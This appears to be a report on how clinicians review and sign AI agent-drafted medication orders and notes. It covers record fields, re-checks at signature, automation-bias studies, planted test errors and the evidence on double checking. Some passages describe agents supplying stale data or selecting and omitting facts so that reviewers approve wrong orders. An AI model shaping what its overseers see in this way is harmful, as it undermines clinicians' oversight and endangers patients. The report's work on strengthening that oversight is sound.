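| Dosage instruction | One tablet by mouth once a day |
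| Supply | 30 tablets for 30 days, no refills |
| Substitution | The pharmacy may supply another manufacturer's version |
| Reason | Heart failure |
| Supporting information | Potassium 4.6 mmol/L and normal kidney function, from blood taken on Monday at 08:00 |
| Earlier prescription | None, because this is a new drug |
| Detected issue | He also takes lisinopril, which can raise potassium too |
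| Note | Repeat the potassium test in one week |
| Requester | Dr Shah, his cardiologist |
| Recorder | Blank |
| Date written | Tuesday, 09:10 |
| Event history | Link to the Provenance entry, which names the agent as author |

The requester field is hard to fill in for an order drafted by an agent, because HL7 defines the requester as whoever initiated the request and is responsible for activating it. HL7 allows the requester to be a device, but here the agent initiated the order and Dr Shah is responsible for it, so the clinic enters her name. The recorder field accepts only people, so the agent can't be entered there either.

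The fields for the reason and the supporting information are optional. The NHS's *Implementation guidance for populating and consuming the FHIR MedicationRequest resource* recommends eleven fields as a minimum, and these two are not among them. An agent could meet that minimum without giving the doctor any evidence for the change.

The day then goes as follows:

- 09:10. The agent saves the draft. The automatic check finds a potassium of 4.6 and raises no objection.
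- 11:30. A nurse takes a new blood sample at the appointment.
- 14:20. The laboratory reports a potassium of 5.4.
- 16:00. Dr Shah opens the draft in her inbox.

If the new result changes nothing in the record, her screen still shows a potassium of 4.6 with the correct date and a passed check. All of this is accurate, but if she signs, the patient starts a drug that the clinic's rule forbids at his current potassium level.

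A second check when Dr Shah signs would prevent this. The checking service would retrieve the latest potassium, find 5.4, and send an urgent card. She could then reject the draft or ask for another blood test first, because damaged blood cells in a sample can make the potassium look higher than it is. The record should therefore show her the conflict instead of silently deleting the draft. HL7 lists advice based on outdated patient data among the safety risks of CDS Hooks.

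This check has to run when Dr Shah clicks to sign, because if it runs only when she opens the draft, it will miss a result that arrives while she is reading. The record could also have warned her at 13:00 that a potassium test was in progress. If the result had arrived a minute after she signed, no check on the draft could have caught it, and the record would have needed a separate alert for new results that conflict with active orders.

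Rechecking the order at signature isn't always enough. If nobody takes a new blood sample and the draft stays in the inbox for three weeks, the check finds the same 4.6 and passes the order again, although the result is now too old to rely on. An expiry time on drafts prevents this. The validity period in a FHIR order applies to the prescription, so the hospital has to set its own limit for drafts, perhaps a few hours for an unstable inpatient and several days for a routine clinic patient. When a draft expires, the record system should alert someone or prompt the agent to prepare a new one, since the patient may still need treatment.

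Suppose instead that the agent detects the new result at 15:59 and replaces the draft while Dr Shah is reading it. The expiry time and the second check might not stop her from signing the wrong version, but tying her approval to the exact content of the order would.

### Signing in batches

Doctors often sign several orders at once. When the orders are for one patient, this can improve the checks, because under HL7's order-sign standard the checking service receives all the unsigned orders from the session together. If an agent drafts orders for both spironolactone and potassium tablets, the service can flag the dangerous combination even though each order might pass alone.

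In CDS Hooks, accepting a suggestion means accepting every action in it. If an agent puts a new drug, a dose increase and a renewal into one suggestion, the clinician has to accept all three or none. These should be separate suggestions, and only actions that depend on each other, such as ending one dose and starting the next, should be grouped. HL7 also lets a service mark some suggestions as recommended, and the record system may preselect those. For medication orders, it seems safer to leave every suggestion unselected.

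A batch that covers several patients is harder to handle. If an agent prepares renewals for 30 people and a doctor wants to approve them together, the record system has to run the order-sign check 30 times, because the check handles one patient at a time. If one patient has a new kidney result that conflicts with the renewal, the system should remove that order from the batch and show it separately. Federal rules prohibit approving several patients' controlled drugs with one signature. FHIR has a field for linking orders that one person authorises at about the same time, which would let a hospital later find every order from the same batch.

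### Signing and correcting notes

Sign-off for a note has fewer steps, and automatic checks are less useful. Software can compare a drug in the note with the medication list, but it can't easily check whether the patient said his chest pain began on Thursday. The evidence for that is the recording of the visit, so a good draft would link each statement to the part of the conversation it came from.

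The signature on a note, like the signature on an order, should cover one exact version. If software later rewrites part of the note, for example to support a billing code, the clinician should have to sign again.

The signed note can also contradict the orders. If Dr Shah rejects the spironolactone order but signs a note that still contains the agent's sentence "start spironolactone 25 mg daily", the next doctor may assume that the patient takes the drug. When a clinician rejects or edits an order, the record system should highlight any sentence in the draft note that no longer matches the orders.

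In the HL7 guide, the clinician is the author of the final report, and the record lists the AI as having assisted. The label for AI-made content can apply to a whole entry or only to part of it, such as the conclusion of a test report. HL7 suggests that later users of the data may want to know whether a person reviewed it. A Provenance entry can record this by naming the verifier, but it can't show how carefully that person read the text.

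Once a clinician has signed a note, an agent shouldn't be able to alter it, only to draft a correction for the author to sign. Provenance entries can help staff find copies of the mistake in other notes, because they can show that a new note was based on an earlier one or quotes it. This works only if the software recorded the link each time, and many older notes will have no links.

### Changing allergy and problem lists

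Allergy and problem entries often take effect without waiting in a queue for approval, so a hospital has to add a separate approval step for them. HL7 accepts that an app for managing allergies may need permission to create, read, update and delete them. An agent that only picks up allergies from conversations needs much less access. It could be allowed to read the list and suggest additions, but not to delete anything.

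Adding an allergy to the record calls for different treatment from removing one. If a patient tells a nurse that penicillin made her throat swell, waiting two days for a doctor's signature leaves her unprotected. The system could show the allergy at once, clearly marked as unconfirmed, and send a clinician a request to confirm or reject it. This causes some unnecessary warnings, and the request needs a deadline so that doubtful entries don't stay for years. Removing an allergy should wait for approval, because a mistaken removal is hard to notice.

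A new diagnosis can usually wait for the clinician's approval, since adding it rarely protects the patient right away. The agent should show the clinician the test results or specialist's letter behind it. Merging two similar diagnoses also needs approval, because an agent might, for example, combine "type 1 diabetes" and "diabetes" under a general heading and lose the information that the patient can't safely go without insulin.

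## Do clinicians catch the agent's mistakes before they sign?

Clinicians catch some mistakes in AI drafts, but in the experiment most similar to sign-off, physicians reviewing drafted replies to patients' messages missed about two thirds of the mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a study of how often clinicians catch errors in agent-drafted orders. Fan and colleagues found that research on medical agents assesses clinicians' oversight less consistently than it assesses accuracy.

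*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an agent designed for clinicians to review. It records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option, so that a clinician can use the record to approve, modify or reject the order it proposes. But its developers tested it only on past cases and left it to future trials to study how clinicians would use the record. For now, the evidence on whether clinicians catch mistakes comes from related tasks such as answering messages, making diagnoses and checking notes.

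### AI-drafted messages with errors in them

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit before "sending". Four drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One got a drug's name wrong, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

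In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

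Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited the draft and still left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that a clinician checked the facts in the draft.

The study was small and the patients were fictitious. Every physician worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. An order is shorter than a message and has separate fields for dose and frequency, which may make some errors easier to see. But the two most dangerous drafts read well and were wrong about what the patient needed, and an agent can make the same mistake with a well-formed order.

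### Wrong advice in experiments on diagnosis

In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

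Doctors given only error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had error-free advice, so the drop in the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large.

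*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants used the advice, although they didn't have to. A clinician at sign-off can't skip the agent's answer, because it is what she has to sign. She may rely on it even more than these doctors did, although she may also know the patient, which could help her notice a mistake.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

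The advice in both experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so neither shows how often clinicians miss errors in daily practice. They do show that training and seniority don't protect doctors from automation bias. This bias can lead a clinician to act on a wrong suggestion, such as a dose that is too high. It can also lead her to overlook a problem because the software didn't raise it, as when the agent fails to stop a drug that it should have stopped.

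### Drug alerts

Doctors had a similar problem with prescribing software long before agents. Clinicians override many of the software's drug alerts, often with good reason, such as when an alert warns about two drugs that the patient has taken together for years. But a doctor who sees many irrelevant warnings gets used to clicking past them, including the occasional one that matters.

Clinicians also follow software when it is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors overall. It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

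Ignoring a good alert and signing a bad draft can both come from a quick click that is right most of the time. A doctor who clicks past an alert is still placing her own order, which she has thought about at least once. If she signs an agent's draft just as quickly, the order may go ahead without anyone having thought about it.

### Errors in AI-drafted visit notes

AI-drafted notes often contain errors that reviewers need to catch. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial note-drafting products and examined the 565 drafts. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. The failures were concentrated in details of allergies and medication, invented patient identities, and physical examinations that never happened. Two of the products described an examination in notes of telephone calls. In one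 consultation, a product recorded a treatment that the clinician had explicitly retracted.

The products had no patient record to draw on, and the rate falls to 24.8% when invented names and dates are excluded. The rate also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues used AI models to check possible errors, and the share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard they applied. Comparing error rates from different studies is therefore risky.

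In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California rated 356 unreviewed AI drafts of notes from their own real visits. They judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft had an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another had an incorrect instruction to continue the same dose of metformin.

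The vendor also measured how much the physicians edited. In the 960 notes with data, they changed a median of 9% of the words, and the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The physicians had found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they rated, so an untouched note isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. The study can't show how many errors remained after signing, because only the physicians who had conducted the visits looked for errors, and nobody compared the signed notes with recordings.

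British family doctors report similar differences in habits. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey with 141 current users, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the documents. 41% correct nearly all of their documents, and 16% correct a tenth or fewer. Some of the 16% may get better drafts and some may read less carefully, but a survey can't distinguish between the two.

The best figures for errors before and after review come from older software that turned dictation into text. *For the record*, a literature review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in those notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review is probably less effective with current drafts, because speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model's errors usually make sense in context. The paper also warns that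 omissions are especially hard to find, since the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

### Why checking gets weaker

Most drafts are right, and reviewers learn to expect that. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a doctor who signs 50 a day sees about one wrong draft a day. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, she sees one every two working weeks, and after hundreds of correct drafts in between, she learns that checking is a waste of time. Biro and colleagues suggest this happened even in their short exercise, where 14 of the 18 drafts were sound.

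Fluent writing makes errors harder to find. Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, call the extra effort this requires a "verification tax". A person writing a hurried note often leaves a question mark or an unfinished sentence where she was unsure. An agent's draft looks equally finished whether it is based on three recent test results or on a guess. Their article is a commentary without measurements, but the missed ketoacidosis in Biro's study fits their argument.

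*For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a day with 20 visits would require an hour and a half of editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing an AI-drafted reply may take longer than writing one, based on research into 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. If checking an order properly takes as long as placing it, doctors save time by using the agent only when they check less.

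*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, lists time pressure among the factors that make clinicians more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Staff seem to anticipate this problem. The 25 German doctors and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) expected agents to reduce routine paperwork but add monitoring and verification.

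The last problem, missing information, is harder to fix with more time. An agent that drafts an order also chooses the facts that appear beside it. Suppose it proposes restarting a blood pressure drug and accurately shows three high readings and a normal kidney test, but never retrieves a note that the patient fainted on the same drug two years ago. The doctor can check every fact on the screen and still make the wrong decision. To find the note, she has to search the chart herself, which is the work the agent was supposed to save her. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify.

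### How many wrong orders get through

A simple formula combines the agent's accuracy with the reviewer's:

wrong orders that get through = orders × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 orders, 2% are wrong, and clinicians catch 70% of the wrong ones. They would stop 14 of the 20 wrong orders and sign the other 6. If they caught only a third, as the physicians in Biro's study did with messages, they would sign about 13.

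Clinicians may catch a smaller share of the agent's errors as those errors become rarer. The figures below are invented to show how much this matters.

| Agent's error rate | Share caught | Wrong orders that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 6 |
| 1% | 70% | 3 |
| 1% | 40% | 6 |
| 1% | 20% | 8 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 4 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 5 |

If an agent makes half as many errors but clinicians catch only 40% of them instead of 70%, the same number get through. If they catch less than 40%, patients are worse off with the more accurate agent. This effect has a limit, because once the agent's error rate is under 0.6%, fewer than 6 wrong orders per 1,000 get through even if nobody checks. The most difficult period is therefore in the middle, when the agent is accurate enough that clinicians stop checking its work but still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

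If a hospital lets its agent draft 3,000 orders instead of 1,000, three times as many wrong orders will get past clinicians, even if the agent's error rate and the share of errors clinicians catch stay the same. The longer queue may well lower the share they catch.

The formula treats all errors as equal, so a hospital should run it separately for high-alert drugs. It also leaves out orders the agent should have drafted but didn't, and correct drafts that a clinician makes worse.

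A hospital can't tell from its own logs what share of the agent's mistakes clinicians catch. In the first example, it would see 14 corrections per 1,000 orders. It would see the same 14 if 47 orders were wrong and clinicians caught only 30% of them and missed 33. When the number of corrections falls, the agent may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped checking. Epic and its customers track how many changes clinicians make to draft orders, but they can't tell from this figure alone which has happened.

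### Planted test errors

A hospital could measure how often clinicians catch mistakes by adding known errors to the approval queue and counting how many of those errors they catch. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a related procedure for testing AI's judgment in science: establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, and introduce one known error. According to the paper, using the procedure in patient care would first require validation with clinical cases.

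A department could plant enough errors to estimate how often its clinicians catch them. If they catch 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%, plus or minus about 13 points. For a single doctor who sees five planted errors a year, the result would be mostly chance. The software would have to ensure that no planted order could become active, and tell the doctor it was a test as soon as they signed or rejected it.

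There is better evidence for planting errors to measure clinicians' vigilance than to improve it. Planted errors are supposed to improve vigilance because people who expect errors look harder. In Biro's study, physicians missed most of the faulty drafts, even though more than a fifth of all drafts were faulty, a much higher rate than any hospital would plant. But the physicians didn't know about the errors or get feedback after each one, and feedback might make the difference. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI advice, but doesn't test whether it works.

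### Showing the evidence before the proposal

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research at the university, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before judging the case themselves. For an order, the record could display the blood pressure readings and kidney results and prompt the doctor for her own decision before showing the agent's draft.

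This would use up much of the time saved, so it makes most sense for a few dangerous changes. It also doesn't help if the agent chooses which facts to show first and chooses badly. It would be safer to pull results by a fixed rule, such as showing the latest potassium for every drug that affects potassium.

Making people stop and think has a weaker record. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing, a technique that prompts clinicians to question their first impression, did not reduce diagnostic errors in a 2014 trial of medical students. The students were checking their own reasoning, not a machine's, so the result may not apply to clinicians reviewing an agent's work.

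Another remedy, separate from showing the source data, is to show clinicians the agent's explanation, but the results are mixed. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment with 101 American radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. In a randomised study that the sepsis article cites, explanations did not fully undo the harm from a biased model.

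*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested people checking an agent that operates a computer and found that they missed small but important errors when they reviewed the usual log of its steps. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. The tasks were not medical, but a hospital that asks its doctors whether a new review screen helps could easily hear that it does, even if they catch no more errors with it.

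### A second opinion on the draft

The most encouraging trial of a remedy is a follow-up to the Pakistan trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 physicians trained in AI. They again assessed six cases, and the advice on three of them contained errors. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each piece of advice. Three other language models produced the ratings.

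These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. A light that turns red on drafts that contain mistakes would draw the reviewer's attention to them. But if all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green on a wrong order, and the doctor will have even less reason to check it.

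### Asking for a reason

When a clinician rejects a draft, an explanation helps the agent with its next attempt. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared a structured correction with a bare rejection after an agent's first error in a case. Across three sets of cases, the agent resolved the error at the next checkpoint 67% to 79% of the time after a structured correction and 16% to 32% after a bare rejection. It resolved 24% with no intervention, so a bare rejection may achieve very little.

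New and potentially harmful problems followed 28% to 33% of corrections, compared with 16% to 25% of rejections without a correction. A clinician who corrects one field should therefore review the entire revised draft, including the parts she had already accepted.

None of this helps her notice the first error, and it may discourage her from acting on a doubt. If doctors must type a reason to reject a draft but can sign it with one click, a tired doctor has an incentive to sign. A hospital could balance this by also asking for a few words on approval, at least for high-alert drugs, or by letting doctors choose a reason for rejection from a list with one click. Doctors required to give a reason for approval could end up pasting a stock phrase without thinking.

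### Fewer drafts and better sorting

The easiest way to shorten the queue is to stop producing drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a response, which gave staff more to read. For orders, an agent could propose only changes that meet a threshold the clinic has set.

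A fixed daily cap on the drafts each doctor reviews would be cruder. It would protect the doctor's attention, but patients over the cap may need changes as urgently as those under it, so someone else would have to review their drafts.

Separating routine changes from risky ones would let doctors spend more of their time on the risky ones. Miura and colleagues propose that specialist nurses check drafted messages and notes first, while medication changes and orders always go to an authorised prescriber. Software could also separate simple renewals from dose changes in the prescriber's queue.

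Sorting helps only if enough of the errors end up in the risky pile. Suppose that, with the same 1,000 orders and 20 errors, doctors catch 90% of the errors in the risky pile, because they read it carefully, and 30% of those in the routine pile. If sorting puts 15 of the 20 errors in the risky pile, about 5 get through, slightly fewer than the 6 in the original example. If it puts only 10 there, 8 get through, which is worse than in the original example.

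Clinicians may also come to assume that orders in the routine pile don't need checking. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on AI that screens prescriptions for pharmacists, warns that people may treat the lack of an alert as proof that an order is correct. Sorting by fixed features, such as the drug and the type of change, at least lets everyone see why an order counts as routine. Planted errors belong in the routine pile too, because people will stop reading it.

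### The case for sign-off

The argument for keeping the clinician's signature is that even a reviewer who catches only a third of errors stops about 7 of every 20 wrong orders. Most wrong orders still get through, but stopping the others will prevent serious harm to some patients.

Clinicians also edit and reject AI drafts. In a study of 200 visits, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, orders such as procedures and laboratory tests were the most frequently edited content (40.0%), and medication prescriptions accounted for 27.3%. Style changes were far less common. The low use of drafted replies in New York also suggests that clinicians don't simply accept drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them. Clinicians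 in these settings were clearly willing to reject drafts, perhaps because many were visibly unsuitable, which will change as drafts improve.

In a hospital pilot reported in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), physicians used AI-drafted text in 57% of 384 discharges. Of 100 summaries with detailed safety feedback, 88 were rated as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. These results are also reassuring, but a sample of 100 could easily miss a severe error that occurs once in 200 discharges.

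Doctors who work without an agent also make mistakes. In the large health system that Spector and colleagues studied, clinicians cancelled nearly 5% of their medication orders within half an hour, many of them because of errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found invented content in 31% of the notes its AI drafted and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. Studies should therefore compare clinicians who review an agent's drafts with the same clinicians entering orders themselves, and count how many wrong orders reach the pharmacy under each method.

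A hospital could run that comparison by randomly assigning clinics to agent-drafted or hand-entered orders and having pharmacists check a sample without knowing the source of each order. It would also need to record how the clinicians reviewed the drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a proposal for pharmacy oversight of agents, says that "human-in-the-loop" can mean anything from a rapid acknowledgement to an independent clinical assessment. A trial in which clinicians independently assess each draft would be weak evidence about a hospital where they only acknowledge drafts quickly.

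## When does a change need more than one approver?

A second approver is worth the delay when a mistake could seriously harm the patient before anyone noticed it, as with the most dangerous changes in the earlier risk grading. The second approver also has to judge the change without relying on the first approver's answer. Hospitals already use several checks that involve more than one person, but few of them are independent in this way.

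### Who checks what today

Three checks stand between a signed order and the patient in many hospitals.

| Check | Who does it | What they compare | Is it independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist verification | A pharmacist, before the pharmacy releases the drug | The order with the patient's allergies, other drugs, kidney function and the usual dose | Partly. The pharmacist has different training but sees the doctor's answer first |
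| Two-person check of chemotherapy and other high-alert drugs | Usually two nurses, just before the dose | The prepared drug, the calculation and the patient's identity with the order | Only if neither tells the other what to expect |
| Nurse's check before a dose | The nurse who gives it | Patient, drug, dose, route and time with the order | Not of the order itself, which the nurse takes as correct |

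In an independent double check, two people each work out the answer alone and then compare results. In a primed check, one person shares information with the other first. If a nurse holds up a syringe and says "this is 5 mg of morphine", her colleague will probably look for 5 mg and find it.

*A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, which is now fairly old, found that of 97 hospitals, 97% required a second check before a dose of injected chemotherapy, 85% for intravenous drugs and 83% for children's doses. Hospitals most often named insulin when asked which other drugs needed a second check.

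Pharmacist verification is the most important check on an agent's mistakes, because a check by two nurses, like a barcode scan, mostly compares the drug with the order and can miss an error in the order itself. Some hospitals also ask nurses to check the dose against a child's weight, which can expose such an error.

### What the evidence on double checking shows

Almost all the research covers nurses giving drugs, so it is better evidence of how two people work together than of how well they would catch an agent's errors.

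*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found 13 studies in five databases, only three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the check. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Nurses carried out between 52% and 97% of the checks their hospitals required. Only three studies reported whether the checks were independent or primed.

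Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney later showed how much that distinction matters when they followed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and included detailed instructions for doing one. A second nurse completed a check for more than nine in ten of these doses, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent.

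Errors were about as common with a mandatory check (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100). The rates are high because the observers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment for other differences, the result was compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error with the check to 21% higher odds. Nurses seldom skipped the check, so the comparison group was small.

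Second checks seemed more useful when nurses chose to request them. Where policy didn't require a check, nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. The doses they had checked had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason for doubt. But nurses who asked for a check were also less likely to be multitasking, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

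Double checking has done better in randomised simulations. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking and planted errors in the scenario. Only a third of the double-checking pairs (7 of 21) found the errors, but only 2 of the 22 single-checking pairs did.

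The best evidence so far on independent checks comes from a simulation trial that appeared in March 2026. It involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and 640 chances to catch an error. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. The pairs took about five minutes longer on each set of drugs.

All of that gain came from experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They also performed worse as the first checker in a pair than alone, apparently because they expected a colleague to check after them.

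The safety organisation ISMP and some researchers disagree about how hospitals should respond to these mixed results. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that double checking reduces errors or harm. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites them as showing that double checking is ineffective. That overstates their conclusion, because most of the studies tested primed checks or didn't say which kind they tested. ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which accepts that good studies are scarce but still recommends independent checks, provided that hospitals use them sparingly.

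The 2026 trial supports ISMP's position for experienced staff, but the Sydney results suggest that a hospital can't get independent checks just by writing a policy. Nursing time is another reason to be selective. The Sydney checks took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checking and 2.98 with single checking. If both figures held in the same hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of nursing time. That may be justified for a fatal chemotherapy error but not for a late vitamin tablet.

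*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, reports a result that points against selective checking. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units that double-checked nothing did not report clearly more errors than units that double-checked everything, which would be odd if checking explained the difference. Units that target high-alert drugs may instead be better at noticing and reporting mistakes.

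### Two reviewers and 20 wrong orders

In the earlier example, an agent drafts 1,000 orders, 20 of them are wrong, and a doctor who catches 70% of the errors signs the other 6. Suppose a pharmacist then reviews the signed orders. The earlier formula gains one more factor, the share of the remaining errors that the pharmacist misses:

| Doctor catches | Pharmacist catches, of what the doctor missed | Wrong orders that get through |
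|---|---|---|
| 70% | No pharmacist | 6 |
| 70% | 70% | About 2 |
| 70% | 30% | About 4 |
| 50% | 30% | 7 |

In the row with about 2 errors, the pharmacist's misses are assumed to be independent of the doctor's. But some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If 14 of the 20 errors are obvious and 6 are subtle, the doctor and the pharmacist could each catch the 14 and miss the 6. Each would have a 70% catch rate when tested alone, but the pharmacist would catch no errors that the doctor missed.

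The 2026 nursing trial suggests that the row with about 4 errors is closer to reality. Nurses working alone missed 33.7% of the errors, and pairs missed 22.3%, so the second nurse caught only about a third of what the first would have missed. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, pairs would have missed about 11%. A doctor and a pharmacist may do better than two nurses because they have different training and notice different things, but nobody seems to have measured this for orders drafted by an agent.

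In the bottom row, the doctor checks less carefully because she knows a pharmacist will look too. Her catch rate drops to 50%, she signs 10 wrong orders, and the pharmacist stops 3. More wrong orders get through than if the doctor had worked alone at her usual standard. A hospital that adds a second approver should measure whether the first one's catch rate falls, for example by planting errors.

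### What makes a second check less independent

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or shorten checks when they are interrupted, have no second nurse available, are short of time, or see little risk. A junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one, and two people can each assume that the other is responsible. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise on giving opioids, staff performed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

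A log with two names in it is poor evidence that two people examined an order. Similarly, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* that having a professional at the end of an AI workflow doesn't show that the review was informed or independent. They found 13 reports on systems that met their definition of an agent, and only two of those described testing the system in live work with nurses.

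AI adds a cause of shared mistakes that the older research doesn't cover. Two people can work in separate rooms, never speak, and still make the same mistake because they both got their information about the patient from the same software.

This could happen in Advocate Health's inpatient pharmacy, where an agent summarises the chart for the pharmacist who verifies the order (HLTH, *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments*, 2026). The pharmacist still makes the decision, but the agent now selects many of the facts she bases it on.

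A hypothetical patient weighed 108 kg two years ago and weighs 80 kg today. He needs a heparin drip, starting at 18 units per kilogram per hour. An agent drafts the order using the old weight and gets 1,944 units an hour instead of 1,440, which is 35% too much. The draft shows "weight 108 kg", and the doctor finds the multiplication correct and signs. If the pharmacist's summary also gives 108 kg, the pharmacist will repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Two professionals will then have approved the order without either checking whether the weight was current.

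Advocate's agent may never have made such a mistake. Neither HLTH nor Epic gives figures on its accuracy or describes it as drafting the orders that the pharmacist verifies. ECU Health, another hospital group, reports no hallucinations from a different agent that writes summaries for nurses arranging patient transfers. That is encouraging, but a summary can also mislead by leaving something out.

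A good argument for these summaries is that a pharmacist with a long queue may not have time to read the progress notes, and a summary that is usually right could help her catch errors she would otherwise miss. It would be useful to compare her work with and without a summary in the time she really has, but no published trial seems to have done this.

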